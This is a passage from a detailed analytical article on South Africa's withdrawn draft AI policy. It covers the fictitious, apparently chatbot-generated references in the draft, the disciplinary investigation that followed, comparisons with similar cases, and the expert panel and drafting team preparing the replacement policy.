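A stronger argument for disclosure is that it can prompt verification. If the drafters had told Malatsi's office that a chatbot supplied some of the references, someone there would surely have looked at the list. But the declaration has to be specific. After reading "We used ChatGPT for editing", a reviewer would have checked the prose, whereas "we used ChatGPT to find entries 5, 9 and 10" would have led the reviewer to check those references. The Daily Maverick's own declaration about the September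 interview was usefully specific. It stated that AI tools had transcribed the conversation, so readers know that a word may have been misheard, although somebody still has to compare the transcript with the recording.

Disclosure also relies on people to volunteer it, and many do not. iAfrica cites UNESCO-backed research from August 2026, which found that around 58% of South African content creators use generative AI and 33% consistently disclose it. In interviews, creators said they feared that disclosure would make their work seem less authentic. iAfrica does not specify whether the 33% is a share of all creators or only of those who use AI. If it is a share of all creators, about 43% of AI users do not consistently disclose (33 is 57% of 58). If it is a share of AI users, 67% do not. Neither figure carries over to a government department, because officials do not sell their personal style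 as content creators do. But officials may have comparable reasons for silence, such as fear of looking lazy or being disciplined, and voluntary disclosure would miss many cases even at the lower figure.

Malatsi made this point himself in May, when he told MPs that it was "incumbent that there is disclosure" but that some people would fail to disclose, intentionally or not, so the department also needed internal guardrails. That two-part standard is better than the one he offered in September, because it covers officials who disclose but are careless as well as those who hide what they did. It would also catch ordinary human mistakes, such as the footnote that cites a paper on Nepal's stock market for a claim about healthcare.

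### The department's new rule on AI use

The department responded with an internal policy on the responsible use of AI. Malatsi announced it on 12 May, along with a review of how the department develops policy, according to Molefe in *Malatsi admits irresponsible AI use in policy drafting, vows tighter oversight*. Two weeks later the department told MPs that it had imposed the policy and was overhauling its drafting, The Citizen reported. The Citizen names the policy but gives none of its provisions, so it is unclear whether officials must only declare their use of AI or must also check the output.

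In May, Malatsi presented the rule as something the department would now enforce. At the committee meeting, Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the uMkhonto weSizwe party, said there was nothing wrong in principle with relying on AI and asked what guidelines the department had for it. In his reported reply, Malatsi described what ought to happen and where the department had fallen short, but did not point to any guideline from the drafting period. If there was none, the September account is weaker, because officials could hardly follow a declaration procedure that nobody had given them. They would still have had a duty not to submit false sources, whether or not they used AI.

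A rule that answered the May diagnosis would need to do at least four things:

- require officials to state which tool they used and for which parts of a document;
- name the person who checks the references, who should not be the person who compiled them;
- apply the same check when no one has declared any AI use;
- keep the record with the document as it goes to the minister and Cabinet.

The third requirement matters most. Under a rule that triggers checks only after a declaration, the withdrawn draft would have passed again.

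### Whether AI also shaped the text

McCrindle thought the fictitious references strongly suggested that somebody had used a language model to draft the policy. On their own, the references are good evidence only that a model supplied part of the list, because an official could have written every proposal unaided and then asked a chatbot for supporting reading.

The policy's wording is separate evidence. Each building block of the policy opens with a few summary paragraphs, followed by a list of "policy interventions" with much the same content. In several places, the summary replaces words from the list with incorrect ones.

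| Summary paragraph | List of interventions |
|---|---|
| Pilot tests of AI policies "to create risks" before wider use | Pilot tests "to identify risks" |
| Public institutions "will be paid to finance innovations" | Government compensates public institutions for helping to build data ecosystems |
| A safety institute "will establish the art of AI safety" | The institute will advance "the science of AI safety" |
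| Pilot projects in healthcare, education, urban planning and national security | Healthcare, education and urban planning given as examples |

A person or a program seems to have reworded the lists by swapping in near-synonyms without following the meaning. Paraphrasing software is known for this, but a language model told to rephrase a text can do it too, as can a tired official working to a deadline. These passages fit Jordan-Dyani's statement about editing with ChatGPT but do not prove it, and a good recent chatbot would be unlikely to turn "identify" into "create". Other errors look human, such as the instruction to review the mandate of the "Artificial Institute of South Africa", which omits the word "Intelligence".

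Whoever produced them, these sentences cast doubt on the claim that the minister's office reviewed the substance robustly. Planning pilot tests to create risks is an error of substance, and a reader could spot it without checking any sources. Either the reviewers concentrated on the main proposals and skimmed the rest, or officials introduced the errors after the last close reading. The ministry could show which happened by releasing its comments on the earlier drafts.

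The altered wording could also have had practical effects. Someone commenting in May on AI in national security would have had to respond to pilot projects that appear in the summary but not in the list, and that quite possibly no official ever decided to propose.

### Whether any proposal rested on a fictitious source

None of the seven fictitious references appears in a footnote, so nothing visibly links them to any proposal. The Daily Maverick (2026) reported in April that the problem affected three of the six pillars and over a third of the policy, but one of the three it named, "Economic Transformation", is not a pillar in the gazetted draft. The text gives no basis for the "over a third" figure either.

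The missing link has at least two possible explanations. Somebody may have added the references late, to make a list consisting largely of submissions from companies and associations look more scholarly, in which case they had no influence on the policy. Or they may be left over from an earlier version that did cite them, in which case a proposal could have been based on an invented finding and stayed in the policy after the citation was removed. The Inayatullah articles in the footnotes don't match those in the list, which suggests that officials did cut and rearrange material, though ordinary sloppiness could also explain the mismatch. Comparing the gazetted text with the versions that went to the minister's office would show whether the references were added late or left over.

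Malatsi also sought to reassure MPs, saying that much of the draft's substance had not been widely contested before the fictitious references were exposed. That is weak evidence that the substance was sound. The public had had the draft for about two weeks of a two-month comment period, and few people had contested the reference list in that time either. McLeod had also attacked the draft's seven new bodies on the first day.

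## Withdrawing the draft and investigating the officials

Malatsi withdrew the whole draft the day after News24's report, so its replacement has to go through Cabinet from the start. He told MPs there was little dispute about the draft's substance. If that was right, he could have corrected the reference list in April and let the comment period run. He could also have paused the comment period while officials checked the rest of the document.

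### Correct, pause or withdraw

Correcting the draft would have been quick. Two officials could have checked the whole reference list in a day, and deleting the seven fictitious references would not have changed the proposals, because no footnote cites them. On 26 April the public still had 45 days to comment, and people already working on submissions could have continued. For example, according to the ANC's *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the party's study group on communications was well advanced in planning its own public consultation on the draft.

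The law firm Fasken predicted in *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) that government would keep much the same general direction once the department had dealt with the citations, because the 2024 framework behind the draft was still in place. Jeanette Morwane, who manages the project, partly confirmed this in July, saying that the draft's principles and vision remained intact but that the department was reconsidering the seven new bodies, according to TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*.

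Few people would have believed a quick correction, because the department had just played the problem down. A corrected reference list from the same officials would have sent journalists looking for more mistakes, and they would have found some, such as the mislabelled ISO standard. A new list would also have left the garbled sentences in the policy's text.

A pause would have dealt with much of this. An outside body such as the Academy of Science could have spent two or three weeks checking the references and wording, and Malatsi could then have chosen between correction and withdrawal knowing how bad the document was. McCrindle had asked for extra time for much the same purpose. A pause would also have preserved Cabinet's approval. But it would have left a document the government knew was faulty before the public, and pauses tend to last longer than planned. If Malatsi had tied this one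 to the disciplinary investigation rather than to a check of the text, it might not have ended yet.

Withdrawal appealed most to people who already disliked the draft. TechCentral's *Withdraw AI policy, Malatsi told, as fake citations row grows* reported several of their views on the Sunday, before Malatsi acted. Khusela Sangoni Diko, the ANC MP who chairs Parliament's communications committee, wanted him to scrap the document, have it properly reviewed without ChatGPT, and republish it only when he could stand behind it. A week earlier, the technology investor Stafford Masie had complained that the draft set up a sprawling governance structure before government had committed any money to computing.

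ASSAf and DLA Piper both described the withdrawal as an opportunity. DLA Piper wanted more support for companies that build AI and more use of existing regulators, and deleting seven references would have achieved neither. But a comment period exists to collect such objections, so they are a better reason to rewrite the policy after consultation than to cancel the consultation.

Malatsi's reasons for withdrawing the draft mainly concerned the fictitious references rather than the proposals. In April he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility, SAnews reported. He added that the department had fallen below the standard expected of the institution leading digital policy. In May he told MPs that the references had placed "a very major question mark" over the document, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department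 Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*.

This is a respectable argument from a department that was about to ask companies to accept audits and human oversight of their AI. Even so, a short pause would probably have served the public better, since it would have delayed the policy by weeks rather than most of a year, and the department could still have withdrawn the draft afterwards. The advantage of withdrawing at once was mainly political, because MPs and commentators were demanding withdrawal and a pause would have looked like stalling.

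### From a post on X to the Gazette

Malatsi announced the withdrawal on the social media platform X. His post ended the consultation in practice, but the Gazette notice inviting comments remained in place, as did Cabinet's approval to publish it. Reversing the notice and the approval took almost seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | Malatsi announces the withdrawal | 0 |
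| 5 June | Minister in the Presidency reports Cabinet's approval | 40 |
| 10 June | Original deadline for comments | 45 |
| 12 June | Notice of withdrawal in the Government Gazette | 47 |

The legal withdrawal came on 12 June, two days after comments would have closed. The official invitation to comment stood throughout the comment period, although the minister had announced that the draft was withdrawn. ITWeb reported that the notice withdrew the draft "in its entirety effective from the date of publication". That presumably means the date the notice was published, but it could also mean 10 April, when the draft was published.

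The gap had little practical effect because a draft policy is not binding. It mattered most to people who were partway through writing a submission. Malatsi did not say in his April statement whether the department would keep the comments it had already received, or whether people should still send theirs. A cautious organisation would have submitted by 10 June anyway.

Cabinet also gave a different reason from Malatsi's. SAnews reported that Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, said a rework would ensure that the policy set national standards on the ethical use of AI. She did not mention the fictitious references in her quoted remarks, and what she said fits the view that the draft needed better content.

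Withdrawing the entire document meant restarting the approval process. In July, Malatsi said that a withdrawn policy "must be born again", which means going through Cabinet committees and eventually public comment, according to SABC News' *Malatsi expects revised AI policy report within weeks*. Correcting only the reference list would presumably not have required repeating those steps.

### What Home Affairs and Deloitte did instead

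Four days after Malatsi's announcement, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs made a different choice. Cabinet had recently approved the department's revised white paper, a formal policy statement. It would limit asylum claims by people who had passed through another safe country and introduce a points system for citizenship, according to *Home Affairs officials suspended over AI 'hallucinations'* by ITWeb's Admire Moyo (2026).

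allAfrica reported that News24 had checked the white paper's 148 references and found 102 of them fake. That is 69%, compared with about 10% in the AI policy. The faults were also more varied. Legalbrief describes links to pages that do not exist, entries that combine two untraceable sources, and existing titles with the wrong authors and dates. The 102 may therefore include real works cited incorrectly as well as invented ones.

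Home Affairs withdrew the reference list but kept the policy. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department said that somebody seemed to have generated the references and attached them afterwards, since the text never cited them. It argued that the false references did not materially affect the policy because it had come out of consultation with the public and other departments.

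The missing citations show that no proposal openly relied on a false source, but they leave unclear what evidence the proposals did rely on. Once the department removed the reference list, readers had even less information for judging that evidence. The department also relied on what it called an initial internal review, which is a weak basis for clearing an entire white paper.

Malatsi could have made the same argument, and he had far fewer false references to explain. One likely reason he did not is that the AI draft had only just gone out for comment, so it was easier to abandon, whereas Home Affairs had finished consulting and had Cabinet's approval for the result. The subject also mattered, because the department writing the country's AI policy could hardly treat the misuse of a chatbot as a clerical lapse, as a department responsible for immigration can.

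Academics alleged that a report the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government contained fake references and fabricated quotations. In 2025 Deloitte told Australia's finance department that generative AI had introduced errors into some footnotes and the reference list, according to iAfrica. It then published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee.

| Document | Extent of the problem | Were the faulty references cited in the text? | Remedy |
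|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Seven of 67 entries, from two published lists | None appears in a footnote | Withdrew the whole draft |
| Home Affairs white paper | 102 of 148 entries, by News24's count | No, according to the department | Withdrew the list, kept the policy |
| Deloitte's Australian report | "Certain citations", in Deloitte's words | Yes, some were in footnotes | Corrected and republished it, refunded part of the fee |

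The AI policy drew the most severe response, although it had fewer known faults than the white paper and those faults were less closely tied to the text than Deloitte's. The milder responses in the other two cases were not necessarily right. An error in a footnote can mean that a finding has no basis, and replacing the reference with a real one helps only if the new source supports the same finding. A government can also reclaim money from a consultant, whereas the South African public has no similar claim on a department that wrote its own policy.

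### The order to investigate and the two suspensions

Before he withdrew the draft, Malatsi had asked his director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, to investigate. On 28 April he wrote to Sangoni Diko that he had ordered a full investigation into the "unacceptable occurrence", Mzekandaba reported. Two days later Jordan-Dyani placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which removes a person from duty during an investigation without a finding of guilt. The department has not named them.

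*Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Admire Moyo, 2026) reports that she called the suspensions an "initial step" and promised that the department would communicate the outcome. In the same statement, she said that "irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the document. She had therefore drawn a conclusion about the cause four days after the withdrawal, while the investigation was still open.

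On 26 May she told the communications committee that the investigation was in its final stages. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of that meeting. The department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings. She expected the hearings to begin within weeks, and the department meant to finish within 60 days. She said the two suspended officials were the ones who had acknowledged the use of ChatGPT.

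Moonstone also reports Jordan-Dyani's explanation of where the fictitious references came from, which ITWeb's report of the meeting omits. She said they came from a document that officials had received from Chile and translated from Spanish into English for background. Sangoni Diko asked whether the false entries had passed from the Chilean document into South Africa's policy. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm that and said the question was still under investigation.

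The explanation is doubtful because four of the seven entries name African journals, including the *Journal of African Law* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, which a document from Chile would have little reason to cite. A chatbot may have added local references while translating or adapting the text, or an official may have asked for some.

The difference matters to the two people under investigation because copying a list from a foreign document in good faith is careless, but asking a chatbot for sources and presenting them as research is considerably worse. The department could test its account by publishing the Chilean document. If the seven entries are not in it, they were added in South Africa.

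### Scapegoats and political responsibility

Several MPs worried that the department was using the two officials as scapegoats for its own lack of oversight, ITWeb reported. Sangoni Diko had already accused Malatsi in April of looking for a scapegoat, "or should we say a scape-bot". Jordan-Dyani replied to the committee that the department's aim was accountability and that it did not want a punitive process or "scapegoating".

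MPs had reason to worry about how the investigation was set up. Malatsi had asked Jordan-Dyani, the head of the department, to investigate her own department. She is responsible for its internal checks, and an investigating officer her department appointed is badly placed to judge her office, let alone the minister's. The people who should have set up a system for checking AI output share the blame with whoever pasted in the references, but the department has announced action only against the two suspended officials.

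Home Affairs also suspended two officials, but it avoided some of this difficulty by appointing one outside law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The review of policy development that Malatsi announced in May is useful for future documents, but it would not reveal whether his department's earlier ones also contain fictitious references.

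The ANC's study group blamed Malatsi himself, saying he had failed "comprehensively" and calling the episode one of the most alarming failures of "ministerial oversight" in the recent history of the country's digital governance. Some of its claims went beyond the evidence. The title of its statement refers to Malatsi's own use of AI in drafting the policy, but nobody has produced evidence that he used it. The study group also said internal investigations had confirmed that the citations were AI-generated, whereas Malatsi had confirmed only that they were fictitious and called AI the most plausible explanation.

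Party rivalry explains part of the tone. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), which joined the ANC in a coalition government in 2024 after campaigning on better governance. Dean Macpherson, a DA colleague in Cabinet, dismissed Sangoni Diko's call for withdrawal as "the very definition of grandstanding". Malatsi withdrew the draft that same weekend.

iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* pointed out that the ANC had criticized the minister without acknowledging that its own Cabinet members and President Cyril Ramaphosa had also approved the draft for publication.

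That is a fair reply to the ANC, but it does not clear Malatsi. Section 92(2) of the Constitution makes Cabinet members accountable to Parliament collectively and individually, so Malatsi answers for the state of the document when it reached his colleagues, even though Cabinet as a whole answers for the decision to publish it. The evidence best supports the view of Phumzile van Damme, a former DA spokesperson on communications, who rejected blaming a junior official and held both the department and the ministry responsible.

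### No published outcome

By early December 2026, more than seven months after the suspensions, the department had not published the outcome of the investigation. The 60-day period from the May committee meeting ended on 25 July. ITWeb in mid-June and SABC News in July both reported that the investigation was continuing, and SABC News reported that both officials were still suspended. There are no later reports on whether the hearings took place, what their findings were or whether the officials have returned to work.

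MPs had a chance to question the department on 17 November, when it was due to update the committee on the policy. The officials who came said they had no mandate to brief the committee, which deferred the item, iAfrica reported.

Labour law may give the department good reasons to withhold names and penalties. Those reasons seem less likely to cover where the references came from, what officials asked ChatGPT to do, or the quality assurance checks. The department could publish those facts without identifying anyone, and they would be most useful to the people now writing the replacement.

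## Who is redrafting the policy and what they expect to change

Malatsi announced a panel of outside experts on 12 May 2026, in the same budget speech in which he admitted the irresponsible use of AI. Two weeks later Jeanette Morwane, the official who manages the project, told Parliament's communications committee that the department would write the next policy and the panel would only advise the minister. Early reports had suggested that the panel would write it. TechCentral wrote that Malatsi had appointed the panel to "rebuild" the draft, and ITWeb wrote that it would "drive the development" of the policy.

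### From the framing document to the final opinion

Malatsi began by giving the panel a framing document. According to *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026), it sets out the government's strategic priorities, the constitutional and legislative principles that apply, and the policy direction for the review. iAfrica reported that each panel member then submitted advisory notes, which a drafting team of officials was analysing in October. The team writes the policy and a separate discussion document. The panel reads both and gives a final opinion.

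This sequence gives Malatsi considerable control over the advice. The panel judges the withdrawn draft partly by how well it fits the framing document. The experts can therefore say when a proposal departs from the government's direction, but their terms do not cover whether that direction is right. If the document already calls for light regulation, a member who prefers binding rules would be arguing outside the panel's brief. Publishing the document would show how much the minister had decided before the experts began.

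Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the panel, described its work to TechCentral on 25 November (Van Rooyen, 2026, *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*). *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, summarises the interview. The panel held a handful of formal meetings. Members also met individually with the drafting team, commented in writing on the main points of agreement and disagreement, and followed up by email. The process was meant to be lightweight, which is reasonable for unpaid people with other jobs, but it is much less work than writing a national policy.

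### The seven advisers and their five tasks

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor of computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) and director of its machine intelligence institute |
| Vukosi Marivate | Associate professor at the University of Pretoria and director of its African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence |
| Alison Gillwald | Professor at the University of Cape Town, also at the research organisation Research ICT Africa |
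| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of the cybersecurity centre at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate at Tshikosi Attorneys |

The terms of reference that the department presented to MPs on 26 May limit the panel to five tasks:

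1. Assess whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound, whether the evidence for them is adequate, and whether they fit the framing document and international best practice.
2. Identify what to revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.
3. Recommend verified, published sources to replace the fictitious references and strengthen the evidence for the policy's positions.
4. Give written opinions on questions from the minister.
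5. Review the draft policy and discussion document at the end of the drafting phase, and give a final opinion on whether they reflect the panel's recommendations and whether any material concerns remain.

The panel was to settle these terms at its first meeting, so the final version may differ.

Replacing the fictitious references is an odd idea, because no footnote in the withdrawn draft cites any of them. Finding a genuine article with a similar title would make the list look better without giving any proposal more support. The useful part of the third task is strengthening the evidence, which means starting from a proposal, such as independent certification of high-stakes systems, and checking whether published work supports it. Some proposals will have no published support, and those should change.

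### MPs' objections to the panel

MPs questioned the panel's composition, the criteria for choosing its members and the extra cost, according to ITWeb's *MPs question minister’s handling of revised AI policy*. They also asked why Malatsi had chosen "six members" (the panel has seven, including Rosman) rather than holding a colloquium with many interested parties.

Malatsi said the panel's members work without pay and the department covers only logistics, such as transport and venues. He said he had looked for a team of manageable size that balanced academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity. He also promised that the panel and the drafters would still engage with outside groups.

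His answer on selection was weaker because he described the mix of skills he wanted, but not how he chose these seven people or whether anyone else proposed names. In *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* (2026), Rejoice Malisa-van der Walt, an information integrity researcher at Stellenbosch University, later wrote that he had "hand-picked" them. A minister may choose his own advisers, and these have relevant expertise. But the panel is also meant to restore trust in his department, and an open call for nominations or selection by the Academy of Science would have done that better.

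The department told MPs that the members had submitted conflict-of-interest declarations, Moonstone reported. Publishing them would be sensible, because readers could judge the advice better if they knew what each member had declared. Irvine's firm, for instance, advises businesses that the policy would affect, as most large law firms do. That is no evidence of bias, and a panel without a commercial lawyer would know less about how companies respond to rules.

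The panel's size matters less than the MPs implied. A colloquium would have heard from more people, but it could not have examined the text as closely as seven experts can. The bigger risk was that the panel would replace wider consultation. In May, Morwane said that broader engagement would happen outside the panel's work before the draft returned for public comment. By late July, she was telling TechCentral that broader consultations would follow once the policy was in place. Khusela Sangoni Diko, who chairs the communications committee, said at the same event that Malatsi had not engaged with the committee on the redraft since he announced the panel.

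MPs also asked whether the department needed outsiders because it could not lead such work itself. Malatsi conceded that it lacked the capability. "The truth of the matter is we don't," he said, according to Moonstone. He hoped officials would learn from the experts during the review. His answer makes the division of work look awkward, because the department's own staff do the writing.

### The drafting team and the State Security Agency

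The department leads the drafting team. According to iAfrica, Morwane said in October that it also includes:

- the Presidency;
- the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation;
- the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition;
- the State Security Agency, the country's civilian intelligence service.

She said the team was put in place "to make sure that we don't have similar challenges". A broader team should bring in more knowledge and expose disagreements between departments earlier, but it will not catch fictitious references unless somebody has the job of looking for them. Several departments had a chance to review the withdrawn draft, and the fictitious references were still missed. A larger team also has more people who might paste in a reference list from elsewhere.

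TechCentral asked Rosman why an intelligence service was helping to write the policy. According to HeadTopics, he replied that the team was meant to include every department capable of producing such a policy itself, and suggested that the other departments on the team deserved more attention than the security side. He explained the general approach but not what the agency contributes. AI does raise questions for an intelligence service, such as foreign access to government data. But the agency also has an interest in how strictly a policy restricts surveillance, so it would help to know which parts of the text it worked on.

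Morwane's list, which may be incomplete, does not include the Department of Employment and Labour. If that department really has been left out, the omission is hard to reconcile with the aim of including anyone who could have written a version, since the withdrawn draft had a whole pillar on inclusive growth and jobs.

### Who will check the final reference list

In May, Malatsi said the panel would "authenticate all references", The Citizen reported. Under its narrower terms of reference, the panel recommends sources and later considers whether the finished documents reflect its recommendations. None of its five tasks requires a member to look up every entry in the final list, including those the drafters added themselves. A false reference would count as a material concern, but only if a member noticed it.

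The panel also had little time. On 25 November it was still waiting for what should be the final version, and the drafting team had to deliver to Malatsi five days later. The seven members could still have checked the references. If the new list has 67 entries like the old one, each member would have nine or ten to check, which would take about an hour and a half at ten minutes per reference. Reading the whole policy closely enough to say whether any material concerns remain takes much longer, and the members would have had to do both in the same few days unless Malatsi accepted comments after the deadline.

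A more serious gap comes after the panel gives its final opinion, which is due at the end of the drafting phase. The department then spends December to February consulting the rest of government. Other departments may ask for new paragraphs during those months, and the drafters may add sources to support them. Cabinet could therefore receive a different text from the one the panel approved. The reference check needs to be done on the final version that goes to Cabinet.

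Rosman said the panel members were told at the start, and several times afterwards, to use AI responsibly. He said they could use every tool available but had to be happy to stand behind anything released with their name on it. This is good advice for the advisory notes, which have named authors, but it works less well for the policy itself, which will probably appear under the minister's name, as the withdrawn draft did, without naming the officials who wrote it.

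Moonstone reports that in May the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, wanted rules on disclosure, validation and accountability, and verification mechanisms that would not depend on officials admitting that they had used AI. The department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other departments. These plans address the right weakness, but when Morwane described the safeguards in October, her reported remarks covered the panel and the drafting team and did not mention a verification system.

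The Academy of Science of South Africa had recommended most of what is missing. Among the priorities that ASSAf published after the withdrawal were:

- disclosure of AI use in policy development;
- human validation of what AI tools produce;
- strong standards for tracing and verifying evidence;
- documentation of methods and information sources;
- independent expert scrutiny and clear accountability.

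The panel provides some expert scrutiny, although the minister chose its members and sets its questions. Documenting sources would do more to prevent fictitious references appearing again. If the drafters recorded where each reference came from and which sentence it supports, anyone, including journalists, could check the list later. The Academy said it intends to contribute through independent review, so the department could ask it to make the final check.

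### What happens if Malatsi ignores the advice

Rosman told TechCentral that the government is free to ignore the panel because the mandate for the policy rests with the minister. He welcomed the department's insistence that the panel is not responsible for the final content. This arrangement is right in principle because Parliament can hold a minister to account, but voters cannot remove a professor from an advisory panel. After the arguments over scapegoats, it also helps that responsibility for the redraft is clear from the outset.

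But the public can hold the minister accountable only if it can see what advice he rejected. None of the five tasks mentions publishing the advisory notes or the final opinion, or requires Malatsi to explain why he departed from them. The redraft will also stay confidential until Cabinet approves it for comment. If the panel warned of a serious problem in December, the public might not hear about it until the spring, or at all.

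Rosman said that panel members keep their academic freedom and may criticise anything they saw during the process. That protection is better than the confidentiality agreements that advisers sometimes sign, but it relies on individual members being willing to attack a policy tied to the panel's reputation, without a published opinion to point to. It would be simpler to publish the panel's opinion in the Government Gazette with the redraft, along with a page or two from the department on the advice it did not follow. Anyone commenting on the redraft could then start from the experts' objections.

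### Existing bodies in place of seven new ones

Rosman had not yet seen how the drafters combined the panel's advice when he gave his interview, so he could describe where the discussion was heading but not what the redraft contains. He was clearest about the seven new bodies proposed in the withdrawn draft. He said the department itself recognised that they were not particularly feasible, which goes further than what Morwane said in July.

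Under the panel's test, the country should create something new if no existing body performs a function and adding it to one would not make sense. Otherwise, it should build on the institutions it has and strengthen them where necessary.

This test would probably remove most of the seven in the withdrawn draft. The Department of Planning, Monitoring and Evaluation could take on much of the work of the proposed centre for tracking service delivery. Universities and the CSIR could do safety research. Existing regulators could audit AI systems in their own fields, if they could hire people with the skills to do it. The insurance fund was among the least developed proposals in the draft, but it might survive the panel's test because no existing body compensates people for harm from AI across all sectors. Even where the test shows a gap, someone still has to decide whether it is worth filling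 and who pays.

Critics of the draft had asked for much the same change. In comments dated 10 June, weeks after Malatsi announced the withdrawal, the industry group ACT (2026) urged the department to apply existing law first and consolidate institutions rather than create more. The Foundation for Rights of Expression and Equality argued that new bodies could duplicate existing work, raise administrative costs and create barriers for start-ups, according to TimesLIVE's *Parliament against creating new AI watchdogs for SA* (2026).

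In the same report, Sangoni Diko called the communications regulator Icasa, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission a "powerful trio" that already had to deal with AI products. She wanted an existing forum of communications and media regulators to coordinate the work. TimesLIVE names Icasa, the Film and Publication Board, the Information Regulator and the .za Domain Name Authority as members of that forum. If that list is complete, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission would have to join before the forum could coordinate all three regulators.

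Using existing regulators avoids the withdrawn draft's overlap between new and old bodies, but the work still has to be funded. Auditing a credit model takes the same specialists whether they work for a new authority or an old one, and a regulator that is given a new function without money for it usually doesn't carry it out.

### National guidelines and sector strategies

The redraft is also expected to leave more to individual sectors. Morwane said in July that the policy would provide national guidelines, which sectors would use to write their own AI strategies, because they understand how their fields work. Rosman supported this because, he said, listing a few priority sectors, as the withdrawn draft did, almost excludes the others.

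The withdrawn draft also planned strategies for individual sectors, so this is less of a break than TechCentral's headline about a "radical rethink" suggests. The difference would be how much the national policy itself requires. Morwane said the department did not want to prescribe. It is unclear from her reported remarks whether the four risk levels will remain, or whether the duties to explain decisions and allow audits at the high-risk level would apply across all sectors.

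It is also unclear who "the sectors" are. If Morwane means regulators such as the financial authorities, a sector strategy could lead to rules that banks must obey. If she means government departments, the strategy would probably be another policy document. If she means industry associations, companies would write the standards for their own conduct. People who call the approach sensible and people who call it too weak may have different groups in mind.

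Nokuthula Olorunju, an attorney and research fellow at Research ICT Africa, makes the strongest case against light-touch regulation in her doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town. According to a September TechCentral report, she does not discuss the redraft but argues that ethical principles lack the force of law and that self-regulation lets organisations choose the commitments that suit them best. Fragmented laws and overlapping jurisdictions also allow misuse because it is unclear which body is responsible. She proposes binding rules based on the Constitution, clearer mandates for existing regulators, and one interdisciplinary oversight body.

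Olorunju and Rosman would both use existing institutions where possible. The panel's test would even allow Olorunju's oversight body if the panel agreed that no current regulator can settle disputes over who is responsible for what. They disagree mainly about whether the rules should be binding. Olorunju has the better case for systems that decide on loans, jobs or benefits, because a person turned down by such a system needs something enforceable, which a guideline is not. For low-risk uses, such as a retailer's product recommendations, guidelines are probably enough.

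In September, Malatsi told Schutters that regulation should enable sectors to grow and not stifle opportunity. Few people would disagree with that aim, but it leaves the difficult cases open for drafters, because the duties that protect borrowers and job applicants also cost companies money.

### Job losses and the evidence for them

Rosman said he saw no long-term path on which South Africa avoids losing a "ridiculous number of jobs" to AI. But he thought there was too little evidence to deal with job losses fully in the policy. He said the discussion was at an early stage, which made it hard to write into a policy document, and the panel had looked for ways to express sensitivity to the issue.

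The department had been far more confident in April, when Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general, told a conference that the draft made preserving jobs a central priority, according to ITWeb's *South Africa’s draft AI policy puts ‘jobs first’ amid automation shift* (2026). He said the pillar on capacity and talent was "really about ensuring AI does not replace jobs". He accepted that there would be some displacement, and said retraining would help people move into other roles.

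Rosman's two statements are compatible, because someone can be confident that AI will eventually replace a great many workers without knowing which jobs will go first, how fast, or whether retraining works. A government needs those details before it can decide, for example, how many call-centre workers to retrain and for what. His caution is also welcome because the withdrawn policy cited fictitious references.

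The policy could say more even with limited evidence. It could commit the government to collecting the missing data through a yearly survey of employers on their use of AI, name a department to report the results, and set a date for returning to the question. The word "sensitivity" does not commit anyone to these or any other steps. None of the panel members' listed posts is in labour economics or a trade union, which may help explain why the panel did not get further.

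The drafters should also apply the same standard to claims about AI's benefits. The withdrawn draft gave no source for its forecast of what AI would add to the world economy. If the redraft leaves out job losses because the evidence is weak but keeps growth forecasts that are no better supported, it will give readers too optimistic a picture.

### Computing, data and local languages

Morwane said in October that discussions were focusing on sovereignty over computing, data and models, iAfrica reported. Computing sovereignty broadly means having enough processing power under national control, and data sovereignty means controlling where the country's data is held and who can use it. She used "model sovereignty" to mean ensuring that large language models can handle South Africa's official languages.

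A model can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. A foreign company's model might handle isiZulu very well, which would satisfy Morwane's definition of model sovereignty but leave the country dependent on that company. A model trained in South Africa on a small budget might be independent but worse for the people who use it. The withdrawn draft did not settle the argument over foreign cloud providers, so the redraft will have to do so, or at least state which data may leave the country.

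In November, Rosman accompanied President Cyril Ramaphosa to Silicon Valley. *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (SAnews, 2026) reports that he said there that South Africa should develop its own capacity and not just rely on what happens elsewhere. Morwane also said that funding for computing infrastructure was missing. In one of her slides, she acknowledged that other countries in the region were moving faster on implementation, and cited Karnak, a national language model that Egypt launched this year.

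The department cannot fill that gap from its own budget. TimesLIVE reported that more than R1.7 billion of the R2.55 billion it received for 2026/27 goes to bodies such as Icasa, the Post Office and the public broadcaster. That leaves at most about R850 million for everything else it does. Any serious plan for computing would need money from the National Treasury, private investors or foreign partners. The implementation road map that officials are drafting alongside the policy would be the natural place to show where that money will come from.

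Morwane said in July that South Africa had signed the agreement establishing the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and that the pact would focus on creating local AI tools. Such help could reduce South Africa's dependence on American companies but increase its dependence on China, which again raises the question of sovereignty.

### The proposal for an AI Act

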